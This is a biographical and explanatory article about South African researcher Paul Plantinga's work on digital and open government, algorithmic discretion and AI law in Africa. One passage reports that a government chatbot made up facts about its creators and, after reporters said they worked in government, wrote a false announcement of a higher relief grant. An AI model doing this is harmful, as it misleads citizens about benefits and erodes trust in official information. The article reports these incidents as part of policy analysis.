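# Paul Plantinga: digital government researcher at South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council

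## From telecoms engineering to open government research

Paul Plantinga is a South African engineer turned researcher who studies how governments adopt digital technology. He works at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public research body for the social sciences and humanities. Since 2019 he has also written on how African governments use and govern AI, beginning with South Africa's municipalities. ICEGOV's *Paul Plantinga*, a biography from a conference series on electronic governance, lists among his projects setting up the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which researches AI policy in Africa. An African government that wants to use or regulate AI can copy systems and rules from elsewhere or build on what it already has. Plantinga had worked on that choice for about a decade, in telecommunications, provincial technology plans and open government, before he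 studied it in relation to AI.

This work deals with both digital government and open government. Digital government, called e-government in older texts, means the use of digital technology in public administration, including internal systems and official decisions as well as the services that residents see. Open government means making the state's information, data and decisions accessible to the public and open to its influence. A government can have one without the other. For example, a tax office may put every form online and still publish nothing about how it chooses whom to audit.

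### Engineering, and a doctorate on borrowed models

Plantinga earned a BSc in 2000 and an MSc in 2004, both in electrical engineering, from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, according to an author profile at The Conversation. He then worked on mobile and internet telephony at Accenture and Saab as an engineer and a solution architect, who designs how the parts of a large technical system fit together.

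By 2009 he was at Monash University, and his subject had shifted from networks to the people who plan them. That year the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, included his poster paper "Digital Inclusion through Localism" in *Innovations for Digital Inclusion*, a conference in Argentina. Telephone companies were then moving to the "next generation network", a single system that carries both voice and data as internet-style packets. Plantinga argued that central, top-down planning is poorly suited to the complexity of such systems and wastes their flexibility. He proposed a "pragmatic" localism, in which communities take part in decisions but keep their links to national and global networks. He applied this framework to one developing country's technology programme, then argued for building the same principles into the new network.

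For his doctorate, which Monash awarded in 2012, Plantinga studied the problem in a rural province of South Africa. Many provincial and local governments in developing countries try to copy the success of admired regions such as Silicon Valley or North Karelia in Finland. Researchers already knew that these attempts tend to go wrong because the borrowed policies do not fit local institutions. In *Alternative rationalities in the governance of information and communication technologies*, Plantinga looked for a deeper mismatch in "rationalities", the beliefs people hold about what technology is for and how development happens. He asked which rationalities informed attempts to govern technology in a rural region, and which had been displaced by the dominant ones.

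He used an interpretive case study, which tries to reconstruct how the people involved understand what they are doing. He compared the rural province with an urban case and sorted the beliefs he found into categories he developed from both the literature and the data. Technological determinism dominated in both places. People expected technology itself to connect poor citizens to knowledge and opportunities in the global market. The rural province also had weaker but significant support for "social shaping", the view that users should lead the development of the technology, and some of those involved thought that people from outside IT should be in charge. Officials and their partners there saw government leadership as critical because the province was so underdeveloped, though they welcomed partners with money or expertise.

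A study designed this way can reveal a suppressed idea, but it cannot show that the province would have done better by following it. With only one rural and one urban case, it is also hard to tell what is typical of rural regions and what is peculiar to this one. Plantinga's more modest stated aim was to make planners aware of the mix of beliefs they work with.

### Who does the research, and who uses the machines

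While working on the thesis, Plantinga joined a study of who writes the research on technology and development, a field known as ICTD. The team searched a large citation index for papers from 1990 to 2009 and presented the results in London in December 2010. Diga, Gitau and colleagues (2011) then wrote about the subject for the design magazine *Interactions*, in *African ICTD research (or the lack thereof)*. Martin (2010), covering the London presentation for the news site SciDev.Net, reported that African researchers and institutions had contributed to 9% of the international papers. The share rose to 13% in some topics, including library science and e-governance, and fell below 1% in computer science. South Africa accounted for over a third of the African papers, Nigeria for 17% and Botswana for 14%.

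The team blamed universities that reward teaching over research, poor access to international journals and what they saw as a northern bias against southern authors. Kathleen Diga, one of the team, said that theories in the field were forming "with little African influence", although people in the field called it participatory. Polly Gaster of Eduardo Mondlane University in Mozambique objected that much of the interesting African work was in doctoral theses, which the index did not cover. The true share of African research was therefore probably higher than 9%. But Gaster also said that the theses stayed on library shelves, where they could have little influence on theory, so her objection weakens the team's conclusion less than it weakens the measure.

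The third early paper, *Digital Doorway* (Stillman, Herselman and colleagues, 2012), has Plantinga among its six authors and describes the use of a public computer kiosk in Zandspruit, an informal settlement near Johannesburg. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research had been installing these rugged kiosks, some of them solar-powered, in poor and remote communities since the early 2000s. The project had begun as an educational one, and the team wanted to turn it into a "living lab", in which residents and researchers develop technology together in the place where people will use it. They treated the relations between the parties as a research problem in its own right, because engineers and social researchers had different ideas of good design. The paper mainly describes an approach and plans, including a sister project with indigenous communities in Australia, so it is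 better evidence of the team's hopes than of any benefit to Zandspruit.

### Inside government, then beside it

According to his HSRC staff page, *Dr Paul Plantinga*, Plantinga managed open innovation and open data projects from 2012 to 2016 at The Innovation Hub, an agency of the provincial government of Gauteng, which contains Johannesburg and Pretoria. Open data means government data that anyone may reuse. Open innovation means looking for solutions outside one's own organisation, for example by publishing a problem and inviting firms or inventors to solve it. The province founded the hub in 2001, and the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance for government openness, repeats the claim that it was Africa's first science and technology park.

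Plantinga most likely moved to the HSRC between 2016, when his Gauteng post ended, and 2019, when he was publishing under the council's name. Neither the staff page nor his other published biographies give a date.

At the HSRC he managed the Policy Action Network, which the council started in 2011 with support from the national science department. HSRC's *Science in Society* describes the network's job as connecting government and civil society with the research, data and people they need to make policy. This work, known as knowledge brokering, is a large part of what the council does. According to HSRC's *From paper to impact*, the council has published more than 40 policy briefs since 2023, each matched to at least one of the government's medium-term goals.

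### Where open government fails

Plantinga's main work in this period was two papers with Rachel Adams, an HSRC colleague who had written a book on transparency and law. Adams later founded the Global Center on AI Governance. She was its chief executive by March 2025, when the Policy Innovation Lab's *AI in Government* (2025) listed her as a speaker at a discussion the Lab held with the South African Presidency.

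The papers examine how open government overlaps with another popular policy idea, "innovation for inclusive development", which holds that poor and marginalised people should share in making new technology as well as in its benefits. In *Rethinking open government as innovation for inclusive development*, Plantinga and Adams (2019) observed that the communities around both ideas had settled on much the same mechanisms: officials, technologists and users designing policies and services together, market-style delivery of public services, and a central role for information technology. They worried that governments adopting these mechanisms uncritically would hand responsibility and public trust to unaccountable networked companies. They saw more promise in grassroots groups of technologists and activists at the edges of the official programmes.

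Plantinga and Adams (2021) examined the subject at greater length in *Can open government support innovation for inclusive development?* They started from South Africa's 2019 White Paper on science, technology and innovation and used policy documents, speeches, news reports and earlier studies to trace four of its instruments: open policymaking, government brokering between inventors and users, the joint design of services, and public procurement of new products.

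Their argument begins with Karl Popper, who defined the open society largely by what it rejects, above all any doctrine's claim to absolute truth. Willmoore Kendall objected in 1960 that a society that makes free speech its highest good has itself adopted an absolute standard. Plantinga and Adams apply this objection to government, arguing that once everyone accepts openness as good in itself, nobody asks which kind of openness is meant or what its drawbacks are. In practice the word covers conflicting values. Innovators want flexibility, speed and close contact with officials, but public administration also has to be lawful and impartial, and to treat rival suppliers alike.

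The White Paper criticises a "risk-averse mindset" among public servants and calls for a more enterprising one. Plantinga and Adams reply that reformers should first find out why the cautious values exist. For example, a procurement official who insists on a competitive tender may be slow, but the tender also stops a minister's friend from simply being given the contract.

The South African cases show what happens when the balance is lost. In 2018, during a severe drought, the premier of the Western Cape, who was white, praised a water-saving device by a white inventor. Social media users accused the inventor of copying a black student, Nkosinathi Nkomo. The inventor denied it, but the quarrel grew into a lasting debate about how officials treat young black innovators. The premier's endorsement was enough to cause this, even though no public money had been spent. Tshwane, the municipality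 that includes Pretoria, paid for a public WiFi scheme through grants, and the auditor general later found the payments irregular. Eskom, the state power company, hired the consultancy McKinsey under a contract that tied the fee to results, and the contract turned out to be illegal.

The Innovation Hub launched OpenIX in 2013, during Plantinga's time there. Public bodies and companies use the platform to post problems for outsiders to solve. By early 2019 it had hosted over 80 challenges, about 70% of which dealt with social problems or public services. The hub then wanted to move towards commercial challenges. Plantinga and Adams read this as the common tension between a platform's social purpose and its need to support itself financially.

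The authors draw on their own experience of joint design projects to describe the problems with them. Small entrepreneurs must sit through repeated unpaid discussions. Supply-chain officials have no procedure for a project whose end product nobody can specify in advance, and it is often unclear who owns the resulting ideas or how the government may buy them. Large engineering and consulting firms can wait out the delays, learn what a department needs, and then present themselves as the only supplier able to provide it. When such a deal collapses in scandal, officials become warier of every outside partner, including the small ones the policy was meant to help.

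The cases show that the conflict of values is real and can wreck a project, but not how often it does. A study built on documents and press reports will pick up scandals more readily than quiet successes, and the paper acknowledges that starting from the White Paper tilts the picture towards the science department's view. The Eskom affair is also an awkward fit, because McKinsey's privileged access was openness towards a partner but hardly towards the public. One could conclude that South Africa needed more open government there, not more careful use of it. The paper partly concedes this when it notes the irony that partnerships with business, a way of opening up procurement, often make it less transparent because the negotiations are confidential.

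They therefore propose changes to procedure. A two-stage tender lets officials discuss needs and solutions with many firms before any of them bids. An independent technical committee can oversee how a public body specifies and judges an innovation, as at the water utility Rand Water. If department heads, rather than a single accounting officer, appointed bid committees, the committees would include people who know the subject, and it would be harder to corrupt a purchase through one person. The state could also publish its contracts in more detail if the law defined precisely what counts as confidential. All of this needs skilled officials, and the authors admit that public bodies short of them have outsourced parts of the work, which creates new risks to impartiality.

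### GovChat, and a first look at AI

Plantinga extended the same concerns to AI in 2019. *AI technologies for responsive local government in South Africa* (Plantinga, Adams and Parker, 2019) was the South African chapter of that year's *Global Information Society Watch*, an international collection on AI and human rights. The chapter examined GovChat, a messaging service that the national ministry for local government had launched with a private company in 2018. Residents could use WhatsApp, the web or the text menus that work on basic phones to send queries to councillors, rate police stations or schools, and look up service requests. The ministry expected the service to give more than 16 million people access to government.

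GovChat had no AI features at that point. Its developers intended to add automated replies and trend prediction in 2019, and questions in ordinary language in 2020. The chapter therefore assesses what the AI might do and reports no results from it. The authors thought the scale plausible because MomConnect, a health service for mothers that ran over similar channels, already had more than two million subscribers.

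They saw real uses for AI in a municipality swamped with repeat complaints, but had doubts about the setting. Mobile data was expensive, and the rural areas with most to gain from remote contact had the worst connections. People had little trust in local government, or in official IT systems after companies had misused the data of people on social grants. Small populations also caused technical problems. A model trained on few records may fit their quirks and predict badly, and in a small town a few details, such as race, schooling and gender, can be enough to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data.

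Plantinga and his co-authors took a position on accountability that they developed in later work. South Africa's data protection act already required "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of automated processing, but they doubted that this was always feasible or useful with adaptive systems, especially where officials could barely explain the software they already had. They preferred broad principles on accuracy, discrimination, audit and redress, together with impact assessments that would bring the public into the discussion. They wanted the rules to cover automated decision-making in general, since municipalities had been using simpler predictive software for years. As a model for limiting automated decisions, they cited a 2014 African Union convention under which no one should face a decision with legal effects based solely on automated profiling.

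Their last argument goes back to the localism of 2009. They wanted AI to strengthen the dealings that people already trusted, not replace them, because people who install technology in local government often underestimate how much depends on residents and officials meeting face to face.

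## How AI changes the discretion of African public officials

After his work on GovChat, which links residents to the state, Plantinga turned to public officials and how much they still decide. *Digital discretion and public administration in Africa* (Plantinga, 2022) reviews research on earlier government computer systems on the continent and considers its implications for AI. He posted the study as a preprint in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, and *Information Development* published it in 2024.

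Discretion is an official's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Plantinga argues that digital systems shift responsibility for these judgements from the officials who deal with the public to the people who design the systems. This matters when a government chooses between copying foreign systems and building on local ones, because a government that buys a foreign system also adopts its designers' judgements.

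### From the counter to the design team

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers, welfare workers and similar officials "street-level bureaucrats". *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of child welfare, follows Lipsky in defining discretion as the ability to use one's own judgement when carrying out policy in complex and uncertain situations. For instance, a law may promise support to a child "in need", but a social worker has to decide whether a particular child qualifies. Together, thousands of such decisions determine how people experience the policy.

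Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers had changed this work in the Dutch agencies that award student grants and collect traffic fines. Officials first began entering cases into programs with fixed fields and options. Later the computers handled most cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff mainly built the systems or helped the public use them. Bovens and Zouridis called this a system-level bureaucracy. Its designers set rules in advance rather than judging individual cases. For example, they define what counts as living away from one's parents, and that definition applies to every student.

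Plantinga applies this argument to Africa. He describes system-level bureaucrats as a "technology-savvy community of officials, consultants and private enterprises", so some of the people who now exercise public discretion work outside government.

AI extends this shift. With ordinary software, a policy team can write a rule, programmers can turn it into code, and anyone with access to both can compare them. With a data-driven model, the developers choose which past cases it learns from, what it predicts and how high a score triggers action, and these choices produce the working rule. Plantinga worries that making policy then becomes hard to distinguish from building a system, and that people who were not appointed to make policy may end up making it.

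He also sees two older problems getting worse. One is epistemic dependence, or relying on a system that one cannot check, and the other is policy alienation, or officials' estrangement from the policies they have to carry out. The first can easily lead to the second, because officials who cannot check a recommendation have little ground for disagreeing with it and may in time stop regarding the result as their own decision.

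Alshallaqi, who studies digital change in public organisations, concludes that system-level and street-level discretion shape each other, rather than discretion simply moving upwards. A clerk who chooses which category to enter on a form still affects the outcome, and designers may rewrite the form once they notice. If that is right, officials at the counter keep more influence than the Dutch account suggests, but they exercise it out of sight, through how they enter data.

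### Why African administrations are exposed

Plantinga thinks African administrations are especially vulnerable when they adopt AI. His citations include studies of foreign aid and African statehood, South African procurement, and digital platforms in countries with weak institutions. This suggests he was thinking of outside funding and design by contractors.

Later writers give reasons consistent with this. Techpoint Africa cites Microsoft's March 2025 announcement that it would spend 5.4 billion rand on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa, partly for government bodies, and warns that governments do not own the infrastructure or system updates in such deals. Kaaniru and Orero's *The Applications, Challenges and Regulation of Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in Africa*, a study from a Kenyan centre for technology law, puts digital skills in sub-Saharan Africa at about half the global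 average. A department short of such skills will struggle to question what a vendor delivers. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence not rush into AI* warns of "premature automation", which means adopting AI before the digital foundations exist to use it well.

The technology has also changed since Plantinga wrote. Negedu, Mamah and Akpan (2026) argue in *Epistemic Delegation and Africa's Future in the Age of AI* that AI agents, which can plan and act with little human control, are different in kind from earlier tools. An official who depends on a model still receives its recommendation and acts on it, but an agent may remove that step.

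### Four considerations

Plantinga's literature review produced four considerations for governments that want to use AI. The African cases below come from other authors, and several are newer than his preprint.

Plantinga begins with the integrity of the recommendations that officials receive, which depends on local working habits and reliable infrastructure as well as the software. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand a month, uses automated checks to decide who qualifies. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups suing the state put the rate of wrongful exclusion through database errors at 33%. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, but even a much lower rate would leave officials passing on many wrong answers. Working habits matter just as much when the software is new. *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of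 Technology Used Without Public Oversight* (McCrindle) reports that South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy that contained at least six sources fabricated by AI. An ordinary check of the references would have caught them.

The next consideration is inclusive decision-making, which means weighing the supposed objectivity of algorithms against the influence of different groups. Gauteng's education department allocates pupils to schools with a fully automated system that considers distance and other factors. Kaaniru and Orero warn that a placement system trained without enough data on disabled people may overlook which schools a disabled pupil can enter. Parents of disabled children would probably notice this omission at once if asked before the system went live.

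Plantinga uses the ideas of exception and accountability together to examine how governments fund, develop, introduce and use platforms. An exception may be an unusual case that a system handles badly, or a project that escapes the normal rules on spending and scrutiny. In 2018 the Zimbabwean government made an agreement with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a facial recognition system. The company received large numbers of photographs to improve its models, which reduced Zimbabweans' privacy. Ghana's data protection law has a related gap. Ghana's data protection commission can order the organisation that controls personal data to comply, but Kaaniru and Orero note that such orders do not extend to a system's developers.

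The last consideration is governments' hope of understanding people and events completely by combining data that separate offices used to hold. Kenya's affordable housing portal, Boma Yangu, combines data on applicants' devices, psychometric profiles, social networks and email with data from phone and utility companies and credit agencies. It uses these to build credit profiles, which the government uses to allocate places in the scheme. A fuller record could help an applicant who has no payslip, but it also gives the state a detailed picture of private life, and an error in any one source can count against the applicant. Plantinga therefore asks how policymakers try to reduce the risks of combining data, as well as what they hope to gain from it.

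### A flagged benefit claim

In a hypothetical example, a street trader applies for a grant with an income limit. Her brother has paid money into her account so that she can buy stock for them both. Under the old procedure, an official asks about the deposit, accepts her explanation and notes the reason in the file. The same official makes the decision, can explain it, and answers to a supervisor if it is wrong.

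Fixed-rule software might count every deposit as income and refuse an application on that basis. The official now only passes on the refusal, because whoever defined income for the program made the decision months earlier. A lawyer can still find that definition and challenge it.

Suppose a department uses a model trained on past fraud to score claims, and holds back every claim above a cut-off. Of 100,000 claims, 2,000 are false. At a low cut-off, the model catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so the department holds back 1,800 false claims and 4,900 honest ones. At a higher cut-off, the model catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%, so the department holds back 1,200 false claims and 980 honest ones. The higher cut-off therefore holds back 3,920 fewer honest claims but lets 600 more false ones through. A minister or parliament should decide how many honest claims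 the state may hold back to stop one false one, but a contractor may make that decision while tuning the model.

The official who opens the trader's file has the formal power to overrule the score, but sees a number, perhaps a warning label, and a queue of other files. The vendor can describe the training data and may be able to list the factors that raised the score. Neither the official nor the vendor can explain why her brother's money counts as income, because nobody decided that it does. If the trader goes to court, the department will normally have to answer for the refusal. Among themselves, however, the official can blame the score, the vendor can reply that an official made the final decision, and the department can say that it relied on expert advice. Some laws offer a remedy, such as the right in Kenya to request a new decision that is not solely automated, but this helps little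 if the new official sees only the same score.

The dispute over the relief grant raises similar problems in practice. Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that a High Court judge found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional in January 2025. In an allAfrica analysis, *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), Mark Gaffley describes the ruling as striking down the automated vetting system. According to Roberts, the groups that brought the case said that 99% of appeals failed. That rate could mean that nearly all the appeals lacked merit or that the appeal process merely repeated the original check.

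When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal in August 2026, the judges questioned whether an online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, so deciding who passes the checks also means deciding how much to spend. The court had not ruled by 25 November, and Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the social development department was waiting for the judgment before settling its policy on basic income support.

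Matching an applicant against databases doesn't require AI, so the grant supports Plantinga's decision to look for lessons in older systems. It also counts against AI exceptionalism, the view that AI differs so much from earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions.

### Bias and corruption at the counter

Discretion also protects the official who takes bribes, favours relatives or dislikes a certain kind of applicant. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) summarises Sparks and Jayaram's argument that automation can make people freer and more equal because they no longer depend on another person's arbitrary will. In *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy agree with Plantinga that discretion is moving to the system level and that AI speeds this up. But they also think AI could be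 more consistent than officials and harder to corrupt, because it ties decisions more closely to the data.

Some African evidence supports them. In *Spurring the Fight against Corrupt Practices through the Digitalization of Public Administration*, Ondobo analysed 51 African countries from 2003 to 2020 and found that digital administration strengthened the fight against corruption. The result covers digitalisation in general, mostly before governments had much AI, and national data cannot show whether corruption fell at service counters while new forms developed around the contracts.

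Plantinga's answer must be inferred from how he frames inclusive decision-making, where he contrasts the "assumed" objectivity of algorithms with the influence of different groups. His earlier work with Adams suggests a further answer. The irregular WiFi payments in Tshwane and Eskom's illegal contract with McKinsey arose in deals with outside partners, and governments obtain most of their software through such deals. A corrupt or careless contract for a vetting system can affect every applicant, not only those whose cases a bribed clerk handles.

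The case for automating officials' decisions is stronger when the data capture the fact a rule depends on, so it is much stronger for school places than for poverty relief. The distance from a home to a school is easy to measure, and an official who can override it may be selling places. Informal income is harder to measure. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that the relief grant's checks miss the real circumstances of informal livelihoods because no human reviews them. Theirs is an opinion piece, but Anastasopoulos makes the same point more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, arguing that tools that rely on statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases and obscure who is responsible.

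### The state as a user of AI

If judgement has moved to the people who buy and design systems, the rules on buying and disclosing those systems matter more than they used to. Few countries have such rules. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Its lead author, Rachel Adams, has written with Plantinga on open government. The index found that 58% had some framework on AI transparency, but only 18% required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and 26% had a framework for buying AI fairly and accountably. Public-sector use was the weakest of the index's five areas, with frameworks in 31% of cases against 42% overall. Adams and colleagues conclude that states increasingly treat AI as something to regulate in the market but not as something to account for in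 their own use of power.

These global figures show that many governments have not regulated the decisions that worry Plantinga most. They count published frameworks and activities, so they don't measure how officials work with the systems they have. Some governments have addressed his concerns directly. The Netherlands keeps a public register of government algorithms. Under Australia's framework, agencies should check whether their own staff understand a system before buying it, and arrange for the supplier to pass on its knowledge, which would reduce epistemic dependence.

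South Africa's public service department launched a chatbot for officials at the end of July 2026. It is called Batho Pele, Sesotho for "people first", after the principles that have guided the public service for 29 years. ITWeb's *DPSA intros multilingual AI chatbot* (2026) names Meta and Juicetel as the department's partners. The chatbot answers questions about policies, circulars and legislation in nine official languages. SAnews' *DPSA to launch Batho Pele AI Chatbot* (2026) describes its main users as managers and corporate services staff. The minister, Mzamo Buthelezi, said the chatbot "does not make decisions" and does not replace human judgement. According to SAnews' *AI chatbot brings Batho Principles to the future* (2026), the government plans to extend it to frontline services, including health, home affairs and the agency that pays social grants.

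Plantinga's study predates the chatbot, so applying his argument to it goes beyond what he wrote. The minister's assurance is formally correct, since an official still signs the decision. But when an official asks the chatbot which circular applies and acts on the reply, the chatbot's answer determines part of the decision. The people who choose the documents, update them and configure the model therefore influence how officials interpret the rules, and two of the three partners are private companies.

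The tool could also make officials less dependent on colleagues. A junior official who once had to trust whichever colleague claimed to know the latest circular can now look for it alone. Much will depend on whether the answer leads to the original text and whether the official has time to read it. Cedras (2026), in *Government's New Anti-Misinformation Chatbot Generates Misinformation*, found that a different South African government chatbot, built for the public, tended to make up facts when it could not find an answer. For example, when asked who had created it, it named two municipal officials with no apparent connection to it. It also wrote a false announcement of a higher relief grant on request, though only after the reporters said they worked in government. This does not show that Batho Pele makes things up, but an official who received a similar invention would need some way to detect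 it.

The planned extension increases the risk, because a manager can usually correct a wrong answer about leave policy later, while a grant official who gets a wrong answer about eligibility may turn away someone with no other income. In the speech *Meta for Government Summit 2026*, Morolong (2026), a deputy minister in the Presidency, said that a public institution's capacity to act depends on what it records, who can retrieve the record and whether it can correct an error. For the chatbot, that would mean keeping the question, the answer and the version of the circular it was based on, so that a refused applicant could find out where the mistake began.

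## The case for building African AI policy on existing law

In his study of officials, Plantinga drew lessons for AI from older computer systems. He and other African researchers then took the same approach to law, asking how far a country could govern AI with the rules it already has for data, electronic transactions and computer models.

Their main paper came out of the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which Plantinga helped to set up. "Responsible AI" means developing and using AI with attention to fairness, accountability, transparency and benefit to society. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries, supported the observatory through a grant to the policy institute Research ICT Africa.

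Plantinga had earlier worked with Gaffley, Kristophina Shilongo and his frequent co-author Rachel Adams, among others, on a landscape study of AI in Southern Africa. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published it in 2022. The study focused on AI, whereas previous legal research had covered how African law applied to automated data processing in general. It also discussed possible harms at a time when African governments mostly stressed the benefits.

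### The argument against AI exceptionalism

By 2024 several African governments were writing national AI strategies and appointing advisory bodies, usually under their ministries of information technology. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues warn that this central response can lead to AI exceptionalism and overlook the rules and institutions a country already has, even though it seems natural because AI can affect almost every sector. Their paper, *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, was published that year in the journal *Data & Policy*, with Oarabile Mudongo, Angelique Umubyeyi, Michael Gastrow and Gabriella Razzano as co-authors.

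They expect exceptionalism to duplicate roles, complicate regulation and make officials more dependent on consultants. For example, a bank that scores borrowers with a model may already answer to the central bank for the model's soundness, to a data protection office for its use of personal data, and to a consumer agency for unfair treatment. If the country creates an AI authority, the bank has a fourth regulator. The new authority needs people who understand credit, and in a country with few of them it must hire consultants or take staff from the other three.

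Governments overlook their own rules because each new technology attracts a new community of advocates, who may not know what happened in neighbouring sectors, and because officials and politicians change posts after elections and take their knowledge with them. The authors propose policy learning, which means studying how rules have worked in other sectors, countries and periods before writing new ones.

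They mainly advise governments on the order of work, which is to strengthen basic data and digital governance, learn what existing rules can do, and then decide whether AI needs more. They find it hard to say how much special treatment AI warrants, but they do not oppose AI-specific law.

### Searching the law of twelve countries

The team organised its review around UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a voluntary text that all 193 member states adopted. The recommendation lists actions for states in areas such as data, education, health and the environment. The researchers used these areas as a framework and searched government websites and legal databases for matching national policies and laws. They looked for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, read the promising documents closely, and revised the framework as they went.

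Most of the documents date from 2018 to 2023, though the team included older ones that were still influential, such as constitutions. The team covered Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe because its research partners worked there, and added Benin and Egypt to bring in West and North Africa. Its close analysis dealt with national strategies and who takes part in them, human dignity and autonomy, and sector-specific rules.

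### One refused loan under two laws

The most mature rules arose because courts and businesses needed to know whether an email, a digital document or an electronic signature had legal force. Botswana's 2014 act on electronic transactions therefore recognises contracts between a person and an automated system, or between two such systems. Mozambique's law gives automated exchanges legal effect even if nobody checked them.

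Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan on her phone. A model trained on earlier borrowers gives her a low score, and the lender's system rejects her application within seconds, without any employee having seen it.

Under clause 20 of the Botswana act, a message counts as the lender's own if it came from a system that the lender programmed, or had someone else program, to operate automatically. The lender therefore cannot disown the refusal by blaming the software or its supplier, unless someone proves that the system did not properly execute its programming. This exception makes sense for fixed rules. If the rule was to refuse anyone who earns less than 3,000 pula a month, and the system refused someone who earns 5,000, it malfunctioned. A trained model has no such written rule. If it marked the shopkeeper down because few people in her district had repaid their loans, it probably worked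 as designed, and the lender remains accountable. But a lender might call any embarrassing result a malfunction, and a court would then have to decide what "programming" means for a model that learned from data.

Even if the shopkeeper wins that argument, she has only established who refused her application. The clause doesn't entitle her to have it reconsidered, and it doesn't set a standard of fairness for the score.

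Zambia's 2021 Data Protection Act provides the second look. Under the Act, a decision based solely on automatic data processing must not have legal or similar effects on a person. Clause 62(3) requires the organisation in charge of the data to safeguard the person's rights, including the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. The shopkeeper could explain that her takings always fall after the harvest and ask someone to reconsider.

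She might have to show that being refused a loan is serious enough to count as a "similar" effect. If an employee had approved the refusal with one click, the lender could argue that the decision was not solely automated. A reviewer may also see only the score, and so have to rely on a system they cannot check. Plantinga and colleagues point out that rules of this kind cover only decisions and personal data. A lender that relied mainly on default rates for her district might therefore argue that the rule does not cover those rates. Even if her complaint succeeds, the lender can keep using the model to refuse loans to her neighbours.

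Rwanda's law comes closer to addressing credit scoring itself, because its definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation or reliability. South Africa's industry codes show why such a definition could matter. In their code, the banks acknowledge that they profile customers by automated means, and they make commitments on transparency and complaints. In theirs, the credit bureaus say they provide neither credit decisions nor the basis for them, and they don't explain how profiling relates to automated decisions. A borrower refused credit because of a poor score could find that the firm that calculated it denies any part in the refusal.

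The shopkeeper can use only her own country's law, so the comparison is more useful to legislators, who can see which clause their own law lacks.

### Rules for models and for data

A right to contest a decision helps after the damage has been done. Banks can catch a bad model earlier through procedures known as model risk management. Typically a bank keeps a list of its models, has them tested by people who did not build them, and monitors whether the models' predictions remain accurate. International guidelines and regulation after the 2008 financial crisis helped establish the practice in many African banks, and Plantinga and colleagues think other sectors could learn from it. A testing team might notice that a model was rejecting almost everyone in one district before any customer complained. However, banks developed these procedures mainly to protect themselves from losses, and a model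 can predict repayment accurately while treating some groups unfairly.

South Africa's code of practice on air-dispersion modelling has a more public purpose. These models predict how pollution from a source such as a factory will spread. The code identifies approved models, and those who use one must give the authorities enough information to make a proper decision. The related rules on environmental impact assessment let affected people learn how the assessors reached their predictions and object to them. A welfare department could do the same with a fraud model by using approved methods, disclosing information to the regulator and giving the people affected a hearing.

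The comparison has limits. A fraud model is harder to check than a pollution forecast, which an inspector can compare with measurements of the air. The department usually investigates only the people the model flags, so it learns little about the rest. Long use also doesn't guarantee that a method is sound. The review cites researchers in French-speaking Africa who found biases in two popular tools for environmental assessment, the Leopold matrix and the Fecteau grid.

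The paper takes an idea about control over data from Namibia, where a 1996 conservation law lets rural communities form conservancies. Each conservancy has a committee that makes sure members know their rights and benefit from local natural resources. Shilongo suggested in 2023 that a community data committee could deal with outside technology companies in a similar way. This would suit the localism Plantinga had argued for in telecommunications, but it remains a proposal. Data is also harder to guard than wildlife, since a company that has copied it no longer needs the committee's consent, and members may disagree about sharing records that concern them individually.

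### Doubts about regulatory sandboxes

Many African governments want to learn about AI through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators in several countries, including Malawi's central bank, already run them, and Benin's AI strategy proposes a controlled environment for AI projects. UNESCO's recommendation also encourages sandboxes, and although the authors used it to organise their review, they disagree with it on this point.

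They accept that a sandbox can teach officials about a particular product and its effect on consumers, but it reveals less about what happens when data-driven services spread through a whole economy. For example, a trial with 500 borrowers may show whether a lending app works, but not what happens when every lender buys the same credit score. They also worry that a sandbox's small, close setting can make dealings between companies and the state even less transparent unless other groups take part and the regulator publishes what it learns. They raise the same objection to pilot projects and public–private partnerships that use proprietary technology under confidential terms. Such projects can bring AI into use before safeguards exist and tie a government to one company's business model.

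They offer the Digital Malawi Project, which the World Bank finances, as a better precedent. It publishes regular updates on bids and contract awards and has a channel for public complaints. This openness would have helped with the confidential deals that Plantinga and Adams criticised in South Africa, though a government may feel less pressure to be open when it pays for a project itself than when the World Bank finances it.

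### Laws on paper

The review's most serious limitation is that it left out court rulings, departments' internal policies, and whether governments had put their laws into practice. The argument depends on existing rules being usable, but a desk review can establish only that they exist. For example, the Zambian clause gives the shopkeeper a right to human intervention, but the review doesn't show whether any Zambian lender has ever provided it.

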